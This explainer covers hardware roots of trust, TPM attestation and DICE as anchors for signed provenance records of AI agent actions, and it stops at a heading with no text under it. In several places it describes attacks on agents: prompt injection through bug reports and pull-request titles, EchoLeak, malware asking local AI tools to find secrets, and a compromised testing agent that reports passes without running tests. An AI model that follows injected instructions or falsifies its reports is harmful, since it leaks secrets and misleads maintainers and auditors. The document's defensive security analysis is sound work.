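# Hardware roots of trust as the anchor for provenance chains in AI agent systems

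## What a provenance chain has to prove

A provenance chain for an AI agent is a linked set of signed records that lets an outsider trace an output back to the agent that produced it, the authority it acted on, the software and model that ran, and the underlying machine. A hardware root of trust is the part of that machine, usually a chip or a protected part of one, that everything above it depends on. The two are worth combining because agents now release code and move money without anyone watching each step, and the evidence of what they did is usually a log written by their own software.

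*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, defines an agentic AI system as one in which a large language model carries out multi-step tasks by planning in a loop, calling external tools, keeping a lasting memory and coordinating with other agents, with little or no human intervention between steps. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the runtime, sends the model its input, runs any commands in the reply and repeats the process, and it also writes the log.

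An action record is a signed entry in such a log that describes a single action by an agent. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes a record that contains an identifier for the action, who or what authorised it (a human approver, a delegated credential, an automated policy), the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. Action records become a provenance chain once they link to one another and to evidence about the machines involved.

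### Hashes, signatures, certificates and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is one line of text or the weights of a large model. The same input always produces the same hash, and changing a single character changes about half the bits. Some different inputs must share a hash, since there are more inputs than outputs, but a random search would need roughly 2^128 attempts to find such a pair. A record can therefore store a 32-byte hash instead of a whole software package, and anyone who has the package can recompute the hash and compare. The hash doesn't show who computed it, since anyone can hash any data they have.

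A valid digital signature shows that someone with access to a particular private key signed exactly this message. The signer holds that private key and a matching public key. In RSA, the oldest scheme in wide use, the signer raises the hash of the message to a secret power *d* and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number *n*. The checker raises that result to a public power *e*, divides by *n* again, and should get the hash back as the remainder. With toy numbers *n* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27, a hash of 2 gives the signature 18, and 18³ = 5832 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 × 11 can work out that *d* is 27, which is why real values of *n* run to thousands of bits.

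The mathematics behind signatures looks less settled in December 2026 than it did a few months ago. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld the details. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) infers from the US National Security Agency's accompanying advice that some elliptic curves, the basis of a more compact alternative to RSA, are no longer considered strong enough, while RSA with an *n* of at least 3072 bits is still acceptable. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic also published a result that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a newer signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, but does not give a practical break. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains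 confident in its post-quantum standards. In a joint statement, the US government agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA said they see no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use.

Age is a problem for provenance because a key can stay in a chip for a decade, and an auditor may check a signature years after the event. Anyone who can compute the private key by then can create backdated records. According to Otto, the NSA's advisory tells organisations to triage equipment they cannot patch. Hardware with a signature scheme fixed in silicon can easily fall into this category.

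A public key is just a number, so a checker needs a reason to connect it with a person or device. A certificate contains the public key and a description of its holder, and is signed by a third party called the issuer. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the specifications in this field, describes how this works in hardware. A manufacturer builds a unique key pair into a device and issues a certificate for it. The device then signs claims about itself and sends them to the checker with the certificate. The issuer's key also needs a certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that the checker accepts because it came with the operating system or from the manufacturer. A certificate does not by itself show that the private key exists in only one place.

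A hash chain protects the order and completeness of a series of records. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so if *r₃* is the content of the third record and H is the hash function, the third hash is *h₃* = H(*r₃*, *h₂*). Editing the second record changes *h₂*, so the third record no longer matches it, and anyone who recomputes the hashes can see the break. An attacker can hide the edit only by rebuilding and re-signing every later record, which requires the signing keys. Removing records from the end requires no keys, because the shortened chain still passes verification. An outsider who keeps a copy of the latest hash can detect both attacks. Public transparency logs do this at scale, and the Trusted Computing Group recommends them for published software but cautions that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected its contents.

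### One package, four records

Suppose the maintainer of an open-source date-parsing package asks a coding agent to fix a bug and publish the result. The agent runs in a virtual machine at a cloud provider. It sends the faulty code to a language model on a GPU server, gets back a patch, hands the testing to a second agent on a third machine, and then publishes version 2.4.1 to a public registry, from which thousands of other programs download it automatically. This process produces four action records.

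| Record | Signer | Action | Authority | Hashes of data | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding agent | Accepts the task | Maintainer's signed grant: fix this bug, publish one release, today only | The request; the old source code | None (start) |
| 2 | Coding agent | Calls the model and receives a patch | Same grant | The input to the model; the patch | Hash of record 1 |
| 3 | Testing agent | Runs the tests on the patched code | Coding agent's signed grant: run tests, nothing else | The patched code; the test report | Hash of record 2 |
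| 4 | Coding agent | Publishes version 2.4.1 | Maintainer's grant | The released package | Hash of record 3 |

Six weeks later, somebody finds a back door in version 2.4.1. An auditor needs to know who authorised that version, which agent acted, which model and software ran, which machine they ran on, and whether anyone has altered the record since.

The records give fairly good evidence of authority. They include the maintainer's signed grant, and the testing agent's permission traces back through the coding agent to the maintainer. The auditor still has to check that every hop narrows the set of permitted actions, which *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the defining constraint on delegation. The auditor can also check the records for alteration, provided that an outsider kept the last hash.

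"Which agent" is already harder to prove, because the signature identifies a key and several agents may hold the same one. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (effectively passwords for programs). The word "agent" is also ambiguous, so Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the particular running process, and the authority delegated to any of these. A thousand copies of the coding agent could be running at once with the same model and configuration, and the auditor needs to identify the one that published 2.4.1.

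The four records provide almost no evidence about the model, the software or the machine. Record 2 can include a model name and a server name, but the runtime filled in those fields. If someone swapped the model for a cheaper or sabotaged one, or modified the runtime, the records could be well formed and correctly signed but wrong. Sokolov says that "the witness is also the suspect", and compares such a log to one written by an aircraft's crew. The crew's log may be honest and careful, but investigators give more weight to the flight recorder because a manufacturer sealed it and someone outside the crew opens it.

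### Where the checking stops

The operating system can check the runtime by hashing its program file before starting it and storing the result. But a tampered operating system can store the hash of the approved file and start a different one, so the start-up code has to check the operating system first, and the firmware that loaded the start-up code has to check that code. A certification document on sec-certs describes trusted-computing designs in which an earlier component measures, or hashes, each component before it gets control of the machine, beginning with the first instruction after a reset. The first component to run has no earlier component to measure it.

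Having two components check each other does not help, since an attacker who controls both can make both checks pass. Adding another layer underneath only raises the same question about that layer. The checks therefore end at a component that people assume to be correct, which the field calls the root of trust. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian glossary of security terms, uses the definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, which describes a part of the system that must always work as intended "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". NIST's *roots of trust* defines it more briefly as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Safari Books Online's *Trust* quotes the Trusted Computing Group's glossary, which defines trust only as an expectation that a device will behave in a particular way for a specific purpose.

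Any component could be designated the root, including the agent's runtime. The case for hardware is that the component assumed to be trustworthy is then small, hard to change after manufacture, and not built by the agent's operator. NIST's *Hardware root of trust* defines such a root as a "combination of hardware and firmware", so it still includes code. As Sokolov concedes, using hardware moves trust rather than removing it, since the auditor now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever judges the chip's evidence.

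Forough and colleagues list four assumptions behind the protections they survey, and a provenance chain anchored in hardware needs all of them. First, the hardware root and its measuring and signing functions work as specified. Second, the measured code is code that the person relying on it meant to trust. If someone tampered with a model's weights before they were first hashed, for example, the hash will match on every server even though the model is poisoned. Third, the cryptography holds, which is slightly less certain than it was in the summer of 2026. Fourth, whoever checks the evidence checks it properly, including whether it is recent.

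Between the root and the auditor lie seven layers. The table runs from the bottom up.

| Layer | In the package example | What an attacker gains by subverting it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | The processor or security chip, with its first key and first instructions | Believable evidence for any firmware at all |
| Firmware | The server's start-up code | An altered operating system under the approved one's hash |
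| Operating system | The kernel and its drivers | Access to the runtime's memory, files and keys |
| Runtime | The program that calls the model, runs the tools and writes the log | Signed records of things that never happened |
| Model | The weights on the GPU server | A patch with a back door, under a respectable model's name |
| Agent identity | The credential that the registry accepts from the coding agent | The power to publish as that agent |
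| Action record | The four entries above | A false history for the auditor |

The real arrangement is less neat than the column. The model runs on a different server from the coding agent, and the testing agent runs on a third. Each machine has its own silicon, firmware and operating system, so sound evidence about one does not extend to the others. Forough and colleagues make the same point about protected memory, where a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the rest of the pipeline.

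### Five attackers

How much of this machinery is worth having depends on who might want to falsify the chain. Forough and colleagues use four classes of adversary, including another tenant on the same cloud server who spies through shared hardware, and a compromised peer agent, such as a testing agent that reports a pass without running any tests. For provenance, it helps to sort attackers by the lowest layer they can reach.

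- Someone who controls text that the agent reads. This attacker hides instructions in a bug report and waits for the coding agent to follow them, a technique known as prompt injection. The EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which Forough and colleagues cite, needed a single malicious email to make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data, with no click from the user. Hardware is no obstacle here. The right agent on the right machine publishes the back door, and all four records are accurate.

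- Malicious code with the agent's privileges. It might arrive inside a library that the coding agent installs, or in a command that injected text persuades the agent to run. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which more than 75% of hostile shell commands succeeded against agents whose runtime had no isolation. Such code can read any file the agent can read, and request anything the agent can request.

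- An administrator, or an intruder who has reached the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and on an ordinary machine can read and change the memory of every program. From there an attacker can replace the runtime, or edit a record in the moment before the runtime signs it.

- A malicious cloud operator. The operator controls the hypervisor, the software beneath the operating system that divides one server among many customers, along with the storage and the network. It can copy a running virtual machine or restore yesterday's version of it. The maintainer in the example has never seen the server and has only the operator's word for which one it is.

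- Someone with physical access to the machine. This person can attach probes to the wiring between chips or swap a memory module, and with enough time and equipment can go after the chip that holds the root of trust. Forough and colleagues count invasive physical attacks as a residual risk, outside what the hardware they survey promises to stop. A cloud operator owns the building, so in practice this attacker and the malicious operator may be the same party.

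## Why a signing key kept in software is not enough

The cheapest way to sign action records is to give the agent's runtime a private key in an ordinary file. This requires no special chip, and the signatures reveal tampering that happens after the records leave the machine. They don't protect against an attacker who controls the machine, even with a longer key or a better signature scheme.

### The indistinguishability argument

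An honest machine signs a record *m* with its private key *k*, producing the signature Sign(*k*, *m*), and a verifier checks the signature against the record and the machine's public key. An attacker who controls all of the machine's state, including its disk and memory, also has *k*. The signing algorithm is public, so the attacker can compute Sign(*k*, *m*) for any *m*, including every record the honest machine could have made. The verifier's check takes the same inputs whether the honest machine or the attacker signed the record, so it must return the same answer. Linking the records with hashes does not prevent this, because the attacker can compute the hashes too.

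In the package example, suppose the attacker controls the machine that should run the tests. The attacker runs none of them, writes a report that all 212 passed, and signs record 3. An uncompromised machine on which all 212 tests passed could have produced exactly the same bytes, so the auditor cannot tell from the record that the report is false.

Doku and Dinda (2025) write in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* that an adversary who knows every secret is "cryptographically indistinguishable from legitimate users". They credit this to Claude Shannon's work on perfect secrecy, though it only requires the signing algorithm to be public. For example, the existing version of NixFleet, which manages fleets of Linux machines, signs each host's compliance reports with the host's SSH key. This key normally identifies the host for remote logins and is stored on its disk. In *RFC-0009*, a draft design for NixFleet,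 the developers concede that once an intruder has the key, an offline auditor can't tell a forged report from a real one.

Encrypting the key file doesn't help much. An agent that runs unattended has to decrypt the file by itself, so whatever unlocks it is also on the machine.

The argument applies only when the attacker has all the state and the verifier has only signatures. Every alternative to a hardware key relies on the attacker lacking some of the state or the verifier having other evidence.

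### Copying a key and misusing it

A signing key kept in software works well against outsiders. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) examines what happens after a package leaves a public registry, when it may pass through a mirror, a company's caching proxy, or a USB stick carried into a network with no internet connection. The registry's own protections, such as strong logins for publishers, don't cover these later steps, but a signature stays with the file and no longer verifies if a proxy changes even one byte. An unsigned checksum on the same proxy would be useless, since whoever replaces the package can also replace the checksum. The paper rates signing as between optional and important when users download directly from a registry, and as important when mirrors or proxies are involved.

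An attacker on the machine can copy the key and sign elsewhere, or leave it in place and get the machine to sign something false. Hardware that never releases its key prevents copying, at least by attackers without laboratory equipment, but may do nothing to prevent false signing. A device that keeps its key secret but can be made to sign false statements is called a signing oracle.

| Attacker | Can copy a software key? | Can misuse a key held in hardware? |
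|---|---|---|
| Outsider who alters records in transit | No | No |
| Someone who controls text the agent reads | Yes, if the agent can read the key | Yes, if the agent can call the signer |
| Malicious code with the agent's privileges | Yes, if the agent can read the key | Yes, if the agent can call the signer |
| Administrator, or intruder in the kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious cloud operator | Yes, by copying the virtual machine | Yes, by altering the runtime |
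| Someone with physical access | Yes, from the disk or memory | Yes, by starting altered software |

Running the signer under its own user account and letting it accept only requests helps protect the key from hostile text and hostile code, because neither the agent nor anything that hijacks it can read the key file. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) collects cases without this barrier. In the Comment and Control attack of 2026, for example, a crafted pull-request title took over several coding agents, which then leaked secrets from their own environment. But the kernel enforces the separation between accounts, so it doesn't protect the key from an administrator or anyone who controls a layer beneath the operating system. Disk encryption with a passphrase that a person types at start-up protects a stolen machine only if it was switched off.

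An attacker who copies a signing key from software can use it anywhere, even after the owner has cleaned the machine. The owner may never notice the theft, because the original key is still in place. If the key is kept in hardware, the attacker needs access to the machine for each new signature and cannot forge more once that access ends. Until then, however, the attacker can collect signatures on false records for later use. A chip that signs whatever bytes it receives will sign records dated last month or next year, unless it adds its own clock reading or counter.

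*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of signed records for images and video, reports that most platforms have hardware that can stop a key from leaving the device, but that protections against an unauthorised program using the key "are very limited". NixFleet plans to move its signing key into a security chip that will sign only if the machine started with the expected software. An intruder who gains full privileges after start-up could still use the key until the next reboot, which NixFleet's developers list as an open problem.

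### Stolen credentials

Copying is the more common attack, and malware already does it in bulk. In the "s1ngularity" attack of August 2025, attackers obtained a publishing token for Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, and released malicious versions. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*, a script in these versions ran on installation, searched the machine for sensitive data and posted what it found to new public repositories under the victim's own GitHub account.

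GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct stolen secrets in 1,079 repositories. Ganesan and others report these figures as 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. The number of machines is probably somewhat lower. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* notes that some victims had several repositories because the malicious package had run more than once.

The thieves had time to use the stolen secrets. About half still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories, and that the share fell to roughly 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens itself. In the meantime, the attackers used stolen tokens to make private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories and found another 82,901 secrets in them.

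The malware also tried to use AI tools already on the machines by asking them to list files worth stealing. GitGuardian reports that the tools produced the requested list on only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried this, and that some explicitly refused. A key that an agent can read is therefore also exposed to anyone who can persuade the agent to find it.

The Shai-Hulud worm, which Ganesan dates to 2025 and 2026, automated the next step. It stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and used them to publish copies of itself inside packages its victims maintained. If such a worm reached the coding agent in the package example, it could release version 2.4.2 from any computer. If the signing key for action records were stored with the publishing token, the worm could also sign matching records.

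Agents store an unusually large number of credentials because they connect to so many services. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools, in which a small program called an MCP server handles each connection. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 88% of open-source MCP servers need credentials, 53% rely on long-lived API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, which can issue short-lived, limited permissions.

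These percentages are less reliable than they look. Skverer's team collected 5,205 repositories, and about 30% of them did not contain a real server, though the study is often described as covering 5,205 servers. A language model classified the rest from their README files, not their code. Skverer warns that the 88% is probably inaccurate, and 26.4% of servers were given an "unknown" credential type. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells credential management for agents. Still, the broad picture agrees with Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), which points out that MCP added OAuth in March 2025 but that many of the services behind the servers don't support it, so users have to hand over API keys.

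Some of those keys end up in public. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. That count includes only secrets published by mistake, not those in configuration files that malware could read on private machines.

Most of the stolen items were access tokens, not keys for signing action records. But the Nx malware also collected SSH private keys, the type NixFleet uses to sign its reports. The same script could have collected a runtime's signing key if it was stored in a file.

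### The Nikon Z6III as a signing oracle

A chip that never releases its key would have stopped the Nx script from copying the key, but it would not have prevented Nikon's failure about a week later, in which nobody stole a key.

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from and how it was edited. Nikon explains that owners load the necessary certificate onto the camera through its cloud service. *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, from heise online, describes how the photographer Adam Horshack soon put a raw file from a camera without the feature onto the Z6III's memory card. He then used the multiple-exposure mode to combine it with a neutral image, such as a black frame, and the Z6III signed the result as its own authentic photograph.

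Horshack later did the same with a picture that no camera had taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format, and inserted the data into a file from a second Z6III that had no certificate. The camera with the certificate signed an exact digital copy. Neither PetaPixel nor heise online reports whether the Z6III keeps its key in a secure chip, but Horshack didn't need the key, because the camera signed pixels without verifying that they came from its own sensor.

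PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) quotes the notice in which Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Nikon then invalidated every certificate it had issued. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because the signatures on their genuine photographs were no better than the one on the pug image. The revocation worked only in part, because cameras that owners did not reconnect to Nikon's cloud went on signing, and in September 2025 the available validation tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The October 2026 firmware changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include no fix for it.

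An agent's signer is in much the same position as the camera's. It receives a finished record from the runtime, and a chip will sign a false test report as readily as a true one. Young and colleagues warn that any secure signing component has to account for its inputs, including how they arrive and which application supplies them. They consider this fairly manageable on phones, which can report whether an application is running unmodified, and especially hard on PCs, where the user has administrator rights. A hardware key is therefore of little value to an auditor without evidence about the software that was allowed to call it.

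### Alternatives to a hardware key

*Forward-secure keys* limit what an intruder can forge, because the runtime erases old private keys before they can be stolen. In the simplest version, the owner creates 365 key pairs on 1 January and has an outside party certify each public key for one day of the year. The runtime signs each day's records with that day's private key and erases the key at midnight. An intruder who breaks in on day 200 finds the keys for days 200 to 365 and can forge records for all of those days, but cannot forge records for the first 199 days. More refined schemes keep a single public key and derive each private key from the previous one by a calculation that is infeasible to reverse.

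Forward security protects past records only if erasing a key really destroys it. A cloud operator who kept a snapshot of the virtual machine from 1 January has all 365 keys, and a forgotten backup can expose them too. An intruder can also delete old records without a key. Records made after the break-in have no protection, so forward security doesn't help if the intruder was already there when the agent published version 2.4.1. It is a good supplement to hardware (Ganesan's design uses both), but on its own it only limits how far back an intruder can forge records.

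With *externally witnessed logs*, an outsider keeps a copy of the latest hash. The verifier can use this copy alongside signatures to detect rewritten or deleted records, even if an intruder has every key and snapshot. The witness must be independent of the operator and keep accurate time, and the auditor must consult it.

A witness of this type can't verify that a record was true when it arrived. An intruder who controls the testing machine during the tests submits the false report first, and the witness dates it correctly. Some outside parties observe the event directly. For example, the package registry records which file it received and when, so its log can confirm record 4. No outside party can confirm record 3 this way, because the tests run entirely inside one machine.

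*A remote signing service* moves the key to a different computer. Young and colleagues favour cloud signing for AI-generated media and consider signing on the user's own offline device generally the least secure option. In the cloud, the people who run the generator and the signing service have a reason to run both honestly, and the user has no administrator rights over either.

A remote signing service would hold the key and sign records sent by the agent's runtime, so an intruder on the agent's machine couldn't copy the key. The service could also limit the number of requests, keep its own log of what it signed, and cut the machine off at the first sign of compromise. But if the service authenticates the runtime with a password or token, that credential sits in software on the agent's machine. Whoever controls the machine can use it to obtain valid signatures on records of their choosing.

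The exception is a service that signs what it observed itself. For example, a model provider could sign a statement that a given input produced a given patch, and an intruder on the agent's machine could not forge it. The auditor would then have to trust the provider to be honest and to protect its own key, which an intruder on the provider's machine could misuse if it were kept in software.

### Timing the machine

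An attacker who holds all of a machine's state still can't make its memory faster. Pioneer and SWATT, two early systems that Doku and Dinda summarise, use this limit to check software without a secret key. A program on the device reads through memory in an unpredictable order and computes a checksum, while an outside verifier times it. Malware has to do extra work to produce the right checksum and stay hidden, which takes more time. Doku and Dinda describe both systems as largely heuristic because neither gives a formal minimum for how much work the malware must do. An attacker may avoid detection by reordering the computation or exploiting predictable regions of memory.

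TrustCheckpoints, their own system, tries to close that gap. The device first restores a known clean snapshot of its memory. The verifier sends fresh random numbers, and the device evaluates a polynomial whose coefficients are the words in its memory. At each step, it multiplies the running total by a random number *x*, adds the next word, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime *p*. With *x* = 2, *p* = 11 and a memory of 3, 1, 4, the totals are 3, then 7, then 18, which leaves a remainder of 7. If malware has replaced the 1 with a 5, the final answer is 4. The real version also scrambles each word with values derived from the verifier's random numbers, so nobody can prepare answers in advance. Each step depends on the previous total, so the device can't split up the work.

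The memory under test is full, so malware has to displace at least one word of it. It needs that word to answer correctly, so it must keep the word in slower memory and swap it back in on every pass. In the prototype, 500 passes over 192 KB of fast memory took 9.59 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. Swapping a single word to main memory on each pass added about 4,000 microseconds in total. Using a region faster than main memory added only 2 microseconds per pass, but the total of about 1,000 microseconds was still more than five standard deviations.

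Doku and Dinda ran each scenario 50 times and missed no attacks under any of three statistical tests. Their false-alarm figures are less convincing, because they report zero false alarms for a test that flags the most extreme 5% of clean runs, which should be a few of the 50. The separation between clean and infected runs is still large, and unlike a signature, the method can check whether a device is still infected after an attacker has learned all its secrets.

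However, these assumptions are a poor fit for a cloud server. The verifier must physically possess the device and connect a trusted timer to it over a link with very steady delays. The processor must run at a fixed speed, other components must stay idle, and the hardware must be unmodified. Over the internet, ordinary variations in delay would obscure a difference of 1,000 microseconds. A dishonest operator could also pass the challenge to a faster machine, since the snapshot is public and the answer does not depend on a device-specific secret.

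Checking a large memory is also slow. A single pass over 4 GB took about 28 minutes, though Doku and Dinda shorten this by testing the fast memory first and then using the code there to hash the rest. They tested one small ARM board and warn that x86 machines, which include most cloud servers, have firmware that outsiders cannot inspect and that can interrupt the processor at any time.

Even if the timing works perfectly, it is not enough for a provenance chain, because the measurement is convincing only to the person who takes it, at that moment. An auditor who investigates version 2.4.1 six weeks later has to rely on that person's statement, signed with a key on yet another machine.

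## Silicon roots of trust and the TPM

The first key comes from the chip's manufacturer, which can put a secret into the chip before anyone else has touched the machine. The manufacturer can also sign a certificate for that secret, which an auditor can check remotely years later. The first measurement, or hash, comes from start-up code that may be in a different component.

### Measuring, storing and reporting

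The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) describes three roots of trust that a machine needs before it can prove anything about its software. The root of trust for measurement hashes the first piece of changeable code. The root of trust for storage keeps the measurements and secrets where software can't alter them at will. The root of trust for reporting signs the measurements so that an outsider can rely on them.

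A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores and reports measurements but does not take the first one. The main processor hashes the first code and sends the result to the TPM, which cannot check it. If the start-up code sends the hash of approved firmware and then runs something else, the TPM will sign a false report, much as the Nikon camera signed pixels that had not come from its own sensor.

Chip designers therefore often put the measuring code in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical layout, so not even an administrator or a cloud operator can change it after manufacture. Ideally, this code runs straight after a reset, hashes the next piece of code, stores the hash and hands over control. But a processor may need to load microcode or set up its memory controller before it can hash anything, and everything involved in those steps is then part of the root too. The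 Trusted Computing Group does not define exactly what the root must contain, because this differs between processors.

A bug in mask ROM lasts as long as the chip. Some manufacturers keep the measuring code updatable, but only with updates they have signed. This lets them fix bugs, but anyone who obtains the signing key can replace the root.

The first key usually starts as a random number of 256 bits or more, which the manufacturer burns into one-time-programmable fuses on the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open design for data-centre chips, stores only an encrypted value in the fuses. The hardware decrypts this value during a cold start, derives the chip's identity key from it, and immediately clears the decrypted copy. This gives some protection against attackers who read the fuses under a microscope, because they still need the decryption key, which is inside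 the hardware.

### DICE

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) combines the fused secret with the measurements, so a chip's keys depend on the software it started. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a chip needs little extra hardware for this, just a 256-bit register for the secret and a latch that hides it until the next reset.

Suppose a chip starts a boot loader (layer 1), which then starts the firmware (layer 2). Leaving out some further inputs, the two calculations are:

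*CDI₁* = KDF(*UDS*, H(layer 1))

*CDI₂* = KDF(*CDI₁*, H(layer 2))

*UDS* is the unique device secret in the fuses and H is a hash function. KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes a secret with other data to make a new secret and is infeasible to run backwards. Each *CDI*, or compound device identifier, is itself a secret despite its name. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* sets out what happens at start-up:

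1. The ROM hashes the boot loader and computes *CDI₁*.
2. It derives one key pair from the *UDS* and another from *CDI₁*. With the private key from the *UDS*, it signs a certificate that contains the public key from *CDI₁* and the boot loader's measurements.
3. It hides the *UDS* behind the latch, destroys the private key derived from it, and passes *CDI₁* and the certificate to the boot loader.
4. The boot loader does the same for the firmware. It computes *CDI₂*, signs the next certificate with its own key, erases *CDI₁* and starts the firmware.

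A toy KDF could add its two inputs, square the sum and take the remainder after dividing by 101. With a *UDS* of 7, a boot loader hash of 5 and a firmware hash of 9, *CDI₁* is 43 and *CDI₂* is 78. If someone alters the firmware so that its hash becomes 10, *CDI₂* changes to 82. If they instead alter the boot loader so that its hash becomes 6, *CDI₁* changes to 68 and *CDI₂* to 71, even though the firmware is unchanged.

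Altered firmware still gets a working key and a valid certificate, but the certificate contains the altered firmware's own hash. To sign as the approved firmware, it would need the value 78, and the boot loader erased the value used to derive it, 43, before the altered firmware started. A verifier follows the certificates from the firmware back through the boot loader to the manufacturer, which certified the public key derived from the *UDS*. The verifier has to read the hashes in each certificate because two chips with identical software have different secrets, so there is no single correct final value to check against.

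Besides the code, the inputs in Google's profile include configuration, the authority that approved the code, and a byte that separates normal operation from debug and recovery modes. Debug mode matters because it can let someone with a cable read memory while the approved code runs. Caliptra also mixes the chip's debug state into its keys.

DICE depends on every layer erasing its secret before it hands control to the next. If an attacker exploits a bug in the approved boot loader and reads *CDI₁*, they can compute *CDI₂* for any firmware whose hash they know. They can then run their own firmware and present certificates for the approved firmware. To make such leaks less likely, the Trusted Computing Group specifies a DICE Protection Environment, a separate component that holds the secrets and gives each layer only a reference to them. Patching the boot loader changes its hash and so produces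 a new *CDI₁* that the attacker does not have. Keys derived from the stolen *CDI₁* still match the old version, so verifiers have to stop accepting that version.

### The endorsement key and the attestation key

A TPM uses longer-lived keys that do not change when the software does. It stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which software can add to but cannot set to an arbitrary value.

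Each TPM normally ships with its own endorsement key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public half. Some manufacturers publish these certificates online. For example, strongSwan's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0* shows a command that fetches the certificate for an Intel TPM from Intel's web server.

A verifier that skips this certificate can't distinguish a TPM from a program that imitates one. Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, built a system that checks players' machines before an online game and tested it against a software TPM in a virtual machine. When their server required the endorsement key to have a recognised manufacturer's certificate, it rejected all 100 attempts. This is more a check that the requirement works than a measure of security, because the emulator had no such certificate, and a more capable attacker would present one from a real TPM.

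The endorsement key generally can't sign reports. It is permanent and unique, so using it everywhere would let any service track the machine. Instead, the TPM generates one or more attestation keys to sign quotes, which are statements of its PCR values. The TPM won't use these keys to sign outside data that could pass for a quote. An administrator can therefore request a quote at any time but can't write its contents, as they could with a chip that signs any data it receives.

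### Credential activation

A new attestation key has no certificate of its own. An attacker could generate one on a laptop, send it to a certificate authority with the endorsement certificate from a real TPM, and say that both belong to the same chip. Credential activation is the challenge that tests this. Google's *Credential Activation* describes the exchange, which works as follows:

1. The machine sends the server both public keys and the properties of the attestation key, such as whether it can leave the TPM. The server checks the endorsement certificate.
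2. The server picks a random secret and encrypts it for the endorsement key, in a form that also depends on the attestation key's name. The name is a hash of that key's public half and its properties.
3. The machine passes the encrypted challenge to its TPM and identifies the two keys.
4. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both keys and they match the ones the server used.
5. The machine returns the secret, and the server can now certify the attestation key.

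A laptop without the TPM can't decrypt the challenge. The real TPM can decrypt it but should not release the secret, because it doesn't hold the laptop's key. The server can also use the exchange to confirm that the key has the right properties. An exportable key would prove little, even if it was inside the right TPM during the test.

The server usually runs this exchange once and records the result in a certificate. Intel's Trust Authority service does this, so its verifier needs only the attestation key's certificate to check quotes. One TPM can hold several attestation keys with certificates from different authorities.

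An attestation key can also certify other keys in the same TPM. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes how the attestation key signs the properties of a second key, so that a certificate authority can verify that the second key can't leave the chip. In the package example, the coding agent's runtime could sign action records with such a second key. The auditor could then trace a record's signature from that key to the attestation key, then to the endorsement key, and then to the TPM's manufacturer.

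### Non-exportable keys and sealing

A TPM can generate a key pair internally and fix the private key to that chip, so software can use the key but never copy it. Sealing protects secrets that have to leave the chip, such as the key to an encrypted disk. The owner encrypts the secret so that the TPM will release it only when certain PCRs hold the values the owner specified. If the owner of the build server seals the disk key to the approved start-up sequence, an intruder who starts the server from a USB stick produces different PCR values and can't get the key. Once released, though, the disk key is in ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the kernel can read it. A signing key can stay inside the TPM, which can allow its use only when the PCRs hold the specified values, as NixFleet plans.

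Software updates change the PCR values, so the owner has to reseal the secret to the new values before restarting or risk being locked out. Google's DICE profile avoids this by deriving a second secret for sealing, which depends on stable inputs such as the authority that signed the code and excludes the code's hash. Data sealed this way remains accessible after an update. But an older version signed by the same authority, even one with a known vulnerability, gets the same secret unless something else prevents the machine from starting it. Google says sealing in this design works well only with a boot process that verifies signatures.

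### Which chip to trust

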